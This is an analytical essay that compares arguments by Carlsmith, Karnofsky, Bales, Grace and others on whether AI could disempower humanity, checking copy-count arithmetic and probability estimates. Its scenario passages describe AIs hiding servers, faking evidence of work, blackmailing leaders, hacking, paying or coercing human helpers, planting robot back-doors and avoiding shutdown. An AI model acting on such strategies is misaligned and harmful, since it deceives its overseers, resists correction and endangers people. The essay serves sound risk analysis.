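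Gradual loss of influence differs from the central scenarios in Carlsmith and Bales. Carlsmith's argument requires misaligned AIs that seek power, so it doesn't cover people who hand over every important decision to AIs that behave exactly as intended. Bales mentions that AI might make the world too complex for humans to understand or shape, which he calls a form of disempowerment, but he reserves "takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power.

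*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI may not be bad at all. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better and even increase our effective control over events. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake. This is a good objection to treating every transfer of decisions as a loss, since people already delegate to doctors and pilots. But patients can change doctors, and the objection is much weaker once people can't take back the power they have delegated, especially if they were wrong to think the AIs were aligned.

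A handover can also come before an attack. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala listed the gradual transfer of the economy to AIs as one way they could gain a decisive advantage, and noted that an AI that had slowly acquired great power might later find a way to increase it suddenly.

### What each outcome takes

Destruction requires the least ability. Sotala notes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal, though getting that authority is the difficult part. The skill needed to use other weapons depends on the defences against them. For example, the skill an AI would need to cause a disastrous pandemic depends on how well the world can detect and treat new diseases.

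Deterrence requires credible weapons and a way to survive retaliation. Carlsmith suggests that AIs may have no "return address", which could give them an advantage because mutual deterrence depends on knowing whom to retaliate against. AIs that openly held a territory would lose much of that advantage. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could spread themselves across many headquarters, or hide while using other people's computers.

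Ruling is harder, because it means controlling billions of people for as long as the rule lasts. Bales suggests that AIs might want to rule us to use our labour, or to stop us from shutting them down or building rivals. Both reasons apply only if the AIs are strong enough to control us but weak enough to need or fear us. Bales calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and isn't sure it exists, because any AI that could overpower humanity might be too capable to care what we did.

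Karnofsky's AIs seem to fit the zone quite well. They have roughly human skills and no bodies, so they would benefit from human physical labor and have reason to worry about human opponents. If they could win, it would be through their numbers, which would not remove that benefit or that worry. Bales's doubt is therefore more of a problem for arguments about superintelligence. His other condition, that force must serve the AIs better than peaceful trade, applies to both kinds of argument.

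### Surviving without humans

If AIs killed everyone, no one would be left to run power stations, repair transmission lines or make computer chips. Karnofsky's AIs could do a remote worker's job but not physical work, so unless machines could do that work, the AIs would soon stop running.

Carlsmith's report doesn't discuss this as a separate problem, but several of its points bear on it. It says that an AI system would find automated factories, laboratories and power grids much easier to control than ones that need human workers. Today's infrastructure is designed for human use, and the factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. Still, a biological weapon such as a virus would be attractive to AIs because it wouldn't infect them and they can keep backup copies of themselves, though a backup is useless without a working computer to run it on.

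AIs could try to avoid depending on human workers by building a robot workforce before they attacked. Karnofsky suggests that they could work with humans, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with hidden "back-doors" that would let the AIs take control later. That would take time, and factories are hard to hide. The AIs might also rely on existing chips and fuel for a while, running fewer copies until their robots could produce more of both. Or they could keep some people alive and rule them, using payment, persuasion or threats to get them to work.

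An AI that depended on people for physical work could still kill everyone if it didn't care about surviving or misjudged how well it would manage alone. But an AI that seeks power because power is useful for its goals would usually want to keep running. For human-level AIs, enslaving or containing people therefore seems a more likely aim than killing them all, at least until robots can do most physical work. Much of that work may already be automated by the time such AIs exist, and then this reason for keeping people alive would disappear.

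MIRI's essay mentions that superintelligences might build "their own independent power supply and supply chains", and explicitly leaves out how they would do so. That omission may be reasonable for a superintelligence, but building such a base is one of the hardest parts of the scenario for human-level AI.

### Why disempowerment and catastrophe are separate

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that AIs will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and his sixth is that this will be an existential catastrophe. He separates them because the first is about who holds power and the second is about whether the result is bad. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. Someone who expected AIs to create a wonderful future could accept the fifth premise and reject the sixth.

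One reason for such optimism is the idea that all very intelligent minds will come to value the same things because those things are right. Carlsmith rejects this with the example of an AI trained to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't lead it to see that it ought to win or reduce poverty. He finds other reasons harder to assess. AIs might have strategic reasons to cooperate with weaker parties, or they might be conscious and enjoy their lives, which would give a future without human control some value. He gives the sixth premise a 95 per cent probability, but says he hasn't thought about it very much.

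Catastrophe is also difficult to define. If we measure humanity's potential by the best future still open to us, a splendid world remains "open" under an AI ruler that could create one, even if the ruler will certainly never choose to. Carlsmith compares this to his own freedom to jump out of a window. We could instead measure the average value of the possible futures, weighted by how likely they are, but then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought might count as a catastrophe. He leaves the matter unresolved.

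He also limits the premise to disempowerment that humans did not intend. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may eventually be the right course, especially if some of them are conscious and have just claims to political rights. He objects to AI systems forcing this on us before we understand what is at stake. Whether a particular division of power is a catastrophe could therefore depend on whether people chose it.

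In Bales's galaxy case, whether humans are disempowered is harder to separate from whether that is bad than Carlsmith's numbered premises suggest. Bales says it is hard to decide whether humans confined to one planet are disempowered without also deciding how bad their situation is, because the worse it seems, the more natural it is to call them disempowered. He mostly avoids judging whether disempowerment is bad, but he notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society to AI is different from a democracy losing control to it.

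## Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky wrote his Cold Takes essay for readers who can imagine people misusing AI but find the idea of AI itself going to war with us comical. He thinks that anyone who doubts the AIs could win such a war will talk past him in nearly every conversation about AI risk, so he starts with the war itself. His case has seven premises, though he doesn't number them:

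1. Developers build an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person could do working remotely from a computer.
2. Training this AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
3. The developer can therefore use the computers that trained the AI to run a vast number of copies at once.
4. The copies earn money and do research, which pays for more hardware and makes each copy cheaper to run, so the population grows.
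5. The copies, and perhaps other AIs, coordinate against humanity.
6. They get hold of somewhere to run that humans can't shut down.
7. They turn their money, research and numbers into enough force to overpower everyone else.

If all seven hold, AI could defeat humanity even though no copy is cleverer than a clever person.

Karnofsky supports these premises unevenly. He backs the second and third with a calculation and devotes an appendix to the sixth, but he assumes the fifth without arguing for it. For the seventh, he lists things the AIs might do, such as building huge amounts of military equipment, disabling most other people's computers or releasing biological weapons, but he doesn't try to show that remote workers could do any of them. He seems to think that an AI population rivalling ours, which nobody could switch off, would have time to find something that worked. His argument therefore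 depends mostly on premises four to six.

### Counting the copies

The numbers come from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, who used the human brain to guess how much computation it would take to train "TAI", or transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that would transform the world economy. Cotra counts computation in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. She measures the cost of running a model in operations per "subjective second", the time in which the model does as much thinking as a person does in one second. Her formula for the cost of training is:

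training operations = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*^α)

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second. *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how long the model has to work at something before it can learn from the result. The part in brackets is the number of these attempts the model needs, which grows with *P*, the number of adjustable values in the model, at a rate that *K* and α describe.

Dividing the training computation by *F* gives the total time the model spends practising, so the second premise is a claim about how much practice an AI needs. When Karnofsky says that the training computation could run several hundred million copies for a year, he is in effect assuming that the AI needed several hundred million years of practice. People learn a trade in about twenty years. If AI could learn as efficiently as a child does, training one would take about as much computation as running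 twenty copies for a year, and the third premise would fail as stated. The developer might still own enough chips to run a vast population of copies, but not because training had required them.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that a copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used for training would be enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same chips could run about 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as many chips, and could run more than a billion copies at once. Both figures assume that the chips run models as efficiently as they train them.

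Karnofsky says that several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times the number of people who work for Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. His figure of 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population is based on a working-age population of about five billion. These comparisons understate how much work the copies could do, because copies don't sleep. A copy running continuously would work about 8,800 hours a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee.

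Karnofsky's inputs are much less certain than his arithmetic. He assumes that running a human-level AI takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, which he describes as about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. But the central estimate in her July 2020 draft is 10¹⁶, a hundred times his figure. Her central estimate for the human brain itself is 10¹⁵, which she raises tenfold because AI designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. Better designs might close that gap by 2036, when Karnofsky's example is set. If they don't, the computation used in his training run could run only about 3 million copies for a year.

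His training figure is also low, but this reduces the number of copies. Cotra's median estimates for training run from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ operations, depending mostly on the effective horizon. Karnofsky says her central assumptions would give more copies than his. With her running figure of 10¹⁶, this is true if training takes more than 10³² operations, as it does in all but the lowest part of her range.

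| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | about 300 million |
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁶ (Cotra) | about 3 million |
| 10³¹ (Cotra's lowest median) | 10¹⁶ (Cotra) | about 30 million |
| 10³⁸ (Cotra's highest median) | 10¹⁶ (Cotra) | about 300 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (largest published estimate for a real model, September 2025) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky) | about 160,000 |

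The last row is an illustration, not an estimate. It uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations because, as of September 2025, that was the largest training run for which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power in AI, had published a figure. Nobody has shown that this much training is enough for human-level AI, or that such an AI would need only 10¹⁴ operations a second. If both were true, the developer could run about 160,000 copies for a year, about as many as one very large technology company employs, or one copy for every 30,000 people of working age.

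Karnofsky notes that his numbers get larger if human-level AI arrives later than 2036, because he expects a later AI to have taken more computation to train. By the same reasoning, if it arrives early, after a much smaller training run, its first population will be much smaller than the one he describes.

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method but values it for setting rough limits. He doesn't claim that her report predicts how AI will arrive. That is a fair defence of using the report to judge which century to worry about. It helps less with the number of copies, because that number is a ratio of two uncertain quantities, and the table's estimates range from enough workers to staff a company to many times more workers than have ever lived.

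### Whether the population would grow

Karnofsky calls the first few hundred million copies "just a starting point". Their owners could use the copies' earnings to buy or rent more hardware, and the copies could research ways to run more of themselves on the same chips. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions, and the AIs could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

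Even on his own figures, Karnofsky's conclusion depends on this growth. The United States has more than 300 million people, an army and nuclear weapons, and it could not conquer everyone else. A workforce of the same size with no territory or weapons would be in a far worse position. Karnofsky says that a hostile population "in the same ballpark" as all humans, or larger, would be a civilisation-level problem, and 300 million copies would have to multiply at least tenfold to reach that size. If they started at 160,000, they would need eleven doublings just to reach 300 million. That would take less than two years if the population doubled every two months, and eleven years if it doubled annually.

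In a 2023 podcast interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky explained why he expects fast growth (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). For most of history, he says, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more resources, and more resources meant more people, so economic growth kept accelerating. A couple of centuries ago, people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children, and growth settled at a few per cent a year. He says AI could restart this loop, because a company can turn money directly into more AIs.

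Karnofsky stresses the efficiency part of this loop. He roughly recalls that researchers had cut the computation needed for a given level of AI performance by a factor of 15 or 18 over somewhere between a few years and a decade. They did this mostly by sitting at computers, thinking of ideas and testing them, which a human-level AI could also do. If the copies make themselves twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies. If twice as many copies can then double the efficiency again, Karnofsky says, it is impossible to tell where the process will end.

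A lot depends on the second "if". Suppose that each doubling of the population leads to only half a doubling in efficiency. After the first doubling comes half of one, then a quarter, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings

The population on a given set of chips would then level off at four times its original size, so 160,000 copies would become 640,000. If each doubling led to another full doubling, the growth wouldn't level off. This model is crude, since it ignores new chips and the discoveries that even a fixed number of researchers would go on making. But it shows that a feedback loop can exist without producing explosive growth. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the same point about AI that improves AI in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace observes that technology already helps people improve technology, and that anyone predicting disaster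 needs evidence that the loop is fast.

Karnofsky acknowledges this dependence, saying that most of what he argues about AI risk "doesn't make much sense without" very fast growth. That makes the fourth premise one of the most important in the argument. He thinks there is at least a decent chance of explosive progress, over months or years rather than days, though he expects some work to go slowly because it needs experiments or construction in the physical world.

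The copies may also earn less than he suggests. He mentions quantitative trading, in which computers buy and sell on small differences in price. Much of this is a contest in which one trader gains what another loses. Grace points out that when every side in such a contest can invest in getting better, nobody ends up richer than before. *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, a forum post, similarly concludes that an AI starting an online business would struggle to earn more than average, because many similar systems would probably be chasing the same opportunities. Neither point applies to a developer that has the only human-level AI, but that advantage would last only until its rivals caught up.

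Grace expects that AI systems will mostly not receive wages, since they don't need them as a reason to work, and that their earnings will go to the humans who own them. The AI population can still grow, because owners who profit from a million copies will want to run ten million, and Karnofsky expects humans to make most of the copies for this reason. But there could then be billions of AIs that own nothing. To "out-resource" us, as Karnofsky puts it, AIs would have to control resources as well as produce them.

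### Many AIs or few

Karnofsky describes two ways the later premises could come true. In the one he thinks more likely, companies use enormous numbers of AIs throughout the economy, perhaps to help make high-level business decisions, drive vehicles and fly military drones. The AIs mostly behave themselves while their numbers grow, because an isolated attack would fail. Now and then someone catches one stealing, lying or breaking into a computer, but the rest of the world keeps using AI.

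Most of these AIs' servers would be in a few places, and if everybody realised what was happening, humans could attack those places or cut their power. Karnofsky's AIs therefore need a "headquarters", which he also uses to explain how they might deter an attack. They could get one by giving human helpers valuable inventions and instructions for making money, then asking them to buy property and rent servers. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. The AIs could also blackmail a political leader or make a deal with a government. They might even use their own company's servers as a headquarters while faking evidence that they were hard at work for it.

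Once a headquarters was ready to attack, AIs elsewhere could help it. Humans could shut down any AI they caught helping, but Karnofsky thinks they would then have great difficulty getting any use out of their own servers and robots. This is a good point even if the AIs aren't brilliant, because a country that had to shut down most of its workforce at the start of a war would be in trouble against any enemy.

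In the other case, humans are cautious and allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky thinks this could be dangerous too, citing Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent a lot of computing power could create a lot of AIs. One AI might break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human helpers and start making money. From outside, this might look like a few people renting servers for a trading business. Karnofsky therefore worries about any single AI that can find enough security holes to get free.

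This second case doesn't need AIs from different companies to cooperate, since all the copies would come from one AI. But that AI would have a much harder task, because it would begin without the large number of copies that makes the argument persuasive. Sotala estimated that hijacked home computers could run about 12,000 copies, assuming each needs 10¹³ operations a second. At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴, the same machines could run about 1,200. An AI that broke into data centres might be able to run more, but it would be using machines that staff are paid to monitor.

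*How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why no human has ever taken over the world, and whether the same obstacles would stop this lone AI. Some probably wouldn't. Most people don't want to rule everyone else, and ambition exhausts them, but an AI needn't share either trait. It might still have too few resources to start with, or settle for a modest success rather than risk deletion. At first it would be more fragile than a person, because deleting a file is easier than killing someone, but it would quickly become much less fragile if it could copy itself.

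The post concludes that human-level AI is "already dangerous", because individual humans can be dangerous and an AI has extra advantages. A commenter on the post was more sceptical about a lone AI. He imagined a path to world domination with a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of stopping the AI. No single obstacle is very hard, but the AI would almost certainly fail at one of them. He added that if someone built a thousand such AIs, one might succeed.

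By Karnofsky's numbers, an AI with a 99 per cent chance of getting past each of a thousand obstacles has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting past them all. If a thousand AIs tried separately, there would be a 4 per cent chance of at least one success. With 160,000 AIs, at least one success would be almost certain.

This overstates the value of copies, because their attempts would not be independent. Copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes, and humans would presumably be on guard after the first few dozen failed coups. Another commenter gave a better reason to fear copies. A would-be conqueror has to stop soldiers from stealing, deserting or overthrowing him. An AI with completely loyal copies would avoid this problem, and might need to put them only in the most important positions. But this advantage comes from loyalty rather than numbers, and Karnofsky doesn't argue that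 the copies would be loyal to each other.

### Objections and replies

Karnofsky argues that AIs could hurt people without having bodies, which many people find hard to see. He says AIs could pay or persuade people to act for them, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money through research and trading. He also relies on his comparison with a hostile population on another planet that can reach us only through the Internet. The comparison works well against the idea that having no body makes the AIs harmless, since much theft, fraud and sabotage already happens over the Internet. But the people on the other planet have homes and power stations that we can't reach, while the AIs would start out running in our data centres, so the comparison assumes that they already have what the sixth premise says they must obtain.

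Karnofsky concedes that humans could hinder hostile AIs by unplugging them, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself. He suggests that even after humans had recognised the threat, the AIs could keep a huge population in a fairly small space, perhaps underground, or hide across many sites.

Karnofsky's own figures make it hard to believe that the largest AI populations could stay hidden. At 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 300 million copies need 3 × 10²² operations a second. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of the best AI chips of the early 2020s, could run ten copies. The whole population would need thirty million of these chips and the electricity to power them. Buying that many chips in secret would be hard, though chips may be far more efficient by the 2030s. A force of 160,000 copies would need only 16,000 chips,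 which would fit in one large data centre. It would therefore be difficult for the AIs to be both very numerous and well hidden, unless they ran on computers where humans already expected to find AIs.

A third objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none will be able to overpower the rest. Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new military technology. He replies that it doesn't help if the AIs as a group want something different from humans and are willing to work together, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with ours. This is correct if the AIs are willing to work together, but Karnofsky assumes that they are, and someone who raises the objection probably doubts it.

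He was less confident in the 2023 interview. He told Wiblin and Harris that near-human-level AIs with their own goals might coordinate badly, or be unable to overcome humans reliably, and so end up cooperating with us a lot. Humans could then use friendly AIs to help build more powerful friendly AIs. He also described how the same calculation of copy-years might favour us. If the first human-level AIs were willing to work on making AI safe, they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of research in a few months. A larger number of law-abiding AIs might then keep dangerous AIs in check, much as criminals are kept in check now.

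Others expect that we would see warning signs and act on them in time. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be signs, but he compares an AI uprising to a revolution, which can break out quickly. In his scenario, the first incidents look like scattered faults, which people could blame on bugs. Governments might be unsure how large the threat was even if an AI headquarters was plainly gathering resources and breaking some rules.

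History only partly supports Karnofsky's reply, since governments also put down many revolts they see coming. His comparison shows that warning signs might not be enough, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't help.

Karnofsky also considers the view that it might be fine for AIs to defeat us, since they may have rights too. If they do, he would like a compromise that respects those rights, but he doesn't expect one from AIs strong enough to win outright. He expects a world that serves whatever goals they happen to have, and those goals might not include beauty or preventing suffering.

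### How much thinking, and for whom

Grace raises a more basic problem, though she was criticising the general case about superhuman AI and not Karnofsky's essay. She says that whether AIs can take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total, an empirical question that the usual argument doesn't address. If all the AIs together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. She describes a future in which AI at first does a tiny fraction of the world's thinking and takes several decades to do most of it, by which time people have had long experience of dealing with its attempts to grab power.

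Grace's other points make the number of AIs matter more. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. She concludes that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and that a single human-level mind cut off from society can achieve almost nothing. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them, so an AI somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be able to match it alone.

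This counts against the lone AI in Karnofsky's second case but supports his first. If large groups are what matter, we should worry about a large group of AIs, and Grace says her argument doesn't rule out great progress by AIs that are together more capable than many people. Even 160,000 copies would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workers. However, many of those workers built and ran enormous plants, which remote workers can't do.

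Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that they disappear if we change the argument slightly. Karnofsky's essay makes one such change by replacing a vague claim about superior intelligence with a number. The table of copy-years shows how much that number can vary.

In the slides *Will AI end everything?*, Grace asks, among other questions, how much new thinking there will be and how much of it will be done by AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own accord. In her 2022 essay, she also asks how much of the agents' thinking serves their own goals instead of the ones people gave them, and how much of that goes towards taking over. Multiplying the answers gives the amount of thinking behind a takeover. For example, if half of 300 million copies are agents, a tenth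 of their effort serves their own goals, and a tenth of that goes towards seizing power, the equivalent of 1.5 million copies are working on a takeover full time. With 160,000 copies, the equivalent is 800. These fractions are invented, but Karnofsky's premise that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity in effect sets all of them close to one.

Grace has since become much more confident about the quantity of thinking AI will supply. In *AI*, Grace (2026) expects AI to soon make thinking far more abundant and far cheaper, as farming did with food. She says this would seem great by itself, but she worries that most of this thinking may end up under the control of a vast number of new agents whose values we don't know.

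Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions suggests one way the fractions in the argument could mislead. They describe how AIs spend their time, but a revolutionary might spend nearly all of his time working in a shop until the day of the uprising, and an AI could likewise spend every hour on its assigned work until then. The time AIs spend plotting matters for preparations such as hiding servers or designing weapons, and humans have a chance to notice it. On the day itself, what matters is how many AIs would join in, and we might learn very little about that from their earlier work.

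## Carlsmith's six-premise argument and the capability it assumes

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates how likely AIs are to try to take power, which Karnofsky simply assumes, as well as how likely they are to succeed. He chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. His argument is that by then:

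1. It will become possible and affordable to build "APS systems", meaning AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
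5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true. For example, Carlsmith's 40 per cent for premise five is the chance that power-seeking AIs disempower humanity, given that they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The table shows his 2021 probability for each premise, and the last column gives the running product.

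| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Much harder to build safe ones than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It grows into permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
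| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he didn't explain there which premises had changed. Modest changes would be enough, since raising only premises three and five from 40 to 56 per cent would bring the product to just over 10 per cent.

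Premises three and five reduce the total the most. If premise five were certain, the total would be almost 13 per cent, so Carlsmith's doubts about whether the AIs would win cut his estimate by more than half.

### How far to trust the multiplication

Carlsmith asks readers to put very little weight on these numbers, and he lists several ways that multiplying many steps can mislead. One is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would have learned that they were capable and that people were bad at controlling them, and both facts would make premise five more likely. Someone who pictures today's world while estimating premise five will therefore get too low a number. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, restates the premises as unconditional claims. This makes them easier to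 discuss one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities would be a mistake because they clearly aren't independent.

People are also reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so an argument can look weaker because its author divides it into more steps. Somebody who never goes above 90 per cent can't give a six-step argument more than 53 per cent, or a ten-step argument more than 35 per cent. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason, Carlsmith describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

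All three problems tend to make the estimate too low. But Carlsmith points out that using very few premises tends to make it too high, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. He tried a version with only three premises, gave them 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The third premise combines premises four to six of the original, which multiply to about 25 per cent. The agreement between the two totals isn't strong evidence, since he admits that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

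When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. The premises' probabilities are multiplied, so small disagreements about each one compound quickly. Six premises at about 46 per cent each give 1 per cent, and six at about 86 per cent each give 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 per cent with his own numbers and then thought 4 per cent was more accurate, which is close to Carlsmith's estimate given how much that estimate varied.

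Carlsmith has two broader doubts that suggest his estimate might be too high. The story feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects detailed pictures of the future like this usually turn out wrong. Also, most of the people he discusses these issues with are friends and colleagues who already worry about them. He says he tried to allow for this, but only hazily.

### What an APS system has to be able to do

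Carlsmith defines an AI system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together, but it has to automate the tasks almost completely.

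Carlsmith says the capability his argument assumes requires neither human-level AI nor superintelligence. A system that could out-hack every human expert would qualify even if it couldn't do a company's accounts. Karnofsky's bar is higher in this respect, because his AI has to be able to do roughly any remote job. But a single copy of Karnofsky's AI might fail Carlsmith's test, because an AI as good as a well-paid software engineer isn't better than the best one. A large team of copies might pass, since Carlsmith lets many smaller systems count as one.

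Carlsmith set the capability threshold low on purpose, to cover any system whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously. He accepts that this includes some systems that might not be very threatening, even in aggregate. He describes the condition as closer to necessary for danger than sufficient. He has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both, and he doubts that one exists.

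Accepting premise one therefore means accepting much less than it may seem. The report opens by discussing the creation of agents much more intelligent than people, which Carlsmith calls playing with fire, but an APS system needn't be much more intelligent than people. He concedes in a footnote that the opening picture may require fuller automation of human abilities than his capability condition does. Premise five covers whether the AIs could defeat humanity.

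The other two conditions concern how the system makes decisions. Agentic planning means planning by the working standard described earlier, which AlphaGo meets and a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet this condition unless it chooses its words to promote an objective of its own. A strategically aware system has a model of the world good enough to work out what it would gain from power. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people turning it off. AlphaGo isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only a Go board. Carlsmith thinks the same is probably true of self-driving cars, whose models cover little beyond the road.

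People might manage without systems like this. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and the danger might push companies towards other designs. For these reasons, Carlsmith puts premise two at 80 per cent rather than higher. But many valuable jobs seem to require planning in a complicated world, and AI systems might develop these properties as a by-product of becoming more sophisticated, whether or not their designers want them.

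Premise three is harder to assess. Under Carlsmith's practical standard, an AI system passes if it wouldn't seek power in any situation it actually meets, even if it would in some bizarre one. He expects reliability in all situations to be very difficult, but is much less sure that meeting the practical standard will be. Training might remove most of the tendency, and testing should expose many of the remaining problems, unless the AI is deliberately hiding them.

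People might deploy the system even if they know about the problem. Carlsmith asks us to suppose that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would also seize power if this got them more of both. Even if everyone knew this, somebody would be strongly tempted to give the chimpanzees real influence during a pandemic, a war or a close Senate race. Other people would then have to use them too or fall behind.

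### Getting power as well as seeking it

Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting it "non-trivial". He points out that an AI could outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin without outperforming the best human organisations with the best available technology. For example, a system that finds security holes faster than any living hacker would still face the security teams of large companies and several intelligence agencies. Those organisations would have their own AI tools, and Carlsmith expects some of those tools to do what people want.

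The AI might try to close the gap by improving itself. But if training it took an enormous amount of computing power, training something better may take even more, and some improvements depend on experiments that can't be hurried. Making copies is easier, though copies also need computing power, which the AI would have to steal, rent, buy or manufacture.

An AI seeking power would do better if nobody noticed. Carlsmith suggests that it might impersonate people or work through a shell company. However, scientific research and manufacturing often need buildings and equipment that are hard to conceal, and by then governments, banks and AI companies would probably be watching for such activity. Karnofsky's AIs have a similar problem, because the chips needed to run hundreds of millions of copies would be hard to hide.

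Hacking would help with almost everything else, since it could give the AI money, information and control of automated machinery. Its success would depend on the defences of the time, which AI will also have improved. The AI could get money through theft, investment or honest trade, but it would be competing with others for it. If factories, laboratories and weapons still needed people to run them, the AI would need human help. It could pay people, promise them health or power, persuade them that its cause was just, or blackmail them.

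Carlsmith also lists broader kinds of social influence, such as lobbying, discouraging certain regulations, spreading mistrust, and backing particular politicians or terrorists. He compares this to Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. That is a modest precedent, because Russia had the resources of a large state and people still disagree about how much difference the interference made.

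As a last resort, AIs could use force. This could mean weapons, surveillance and confinement, or simply not caring whether humans still had food, clean water and a habitable climate. Carlsmith thinks AIs could use force without hating anybody, if they found that humans were in the way. But he also says an AI might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. And people might succeed in training an AI never to harm humans directly, even though it still sought power by other means.

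These mechanisms matter most to an AI that beats the best individuals but not the best organisations, and the obvious way for such an AI to become an organisation is to copy itself. Carlsmith expects copies to coordinate and share information much better than human groups, and he thinks AIs with fairly different objectives might also cooperate against us. Karnofsky's calculation therefore partly supports premise five, but it fully supports it only if the AI is a generalist. A million copies of a brilliant hacker would be a serious threat to computer networks, but they wouldn't know how to run a factory or a war.

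### Slow take-offs and second chances

Discussions of AI risk often focus on "take-off", the move from one level of AI capability to a much higher and more dangerous one. Carlsmith separates several ideas that people tend to treat as one. Take-off might be fast, or much faster than earlier trends would suggest. It might leave one group far ahead of the rest. AI systems might drive it by speeding up AI research, and in the extreme case a single system might do this by repeatedly improving itself. These don't have to happen together, since several competing companies could, for instance, go through a fast take-off at a similar pace.

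Carlsmith does not assume a sudden jump to superintelligence or a single dominant AI, because he thinks that several competing AIs could disempower humans as thoroughly as one. This makes his argument much harder to dismiss than one that depends on such a jump. Slower progress would also give humans more time to react, which is one of the main reasons he gives premise five a probability of only 40 per cent.

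Faster AI progress would still matter, because people would have less time to learn from AI's failures and a lead of a few months would give a bigger advantage to whoever held it, including a misaligned AI.

Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice that an AI is seeking power and stop it. This would be easy in some cases, such as when a laboratory catches its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be far harder if the AI had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. He thinks we will probably see early failures in weaker systems, which he calls "warning shots", and that each one could lead to recalls, new laws and better safety practices.

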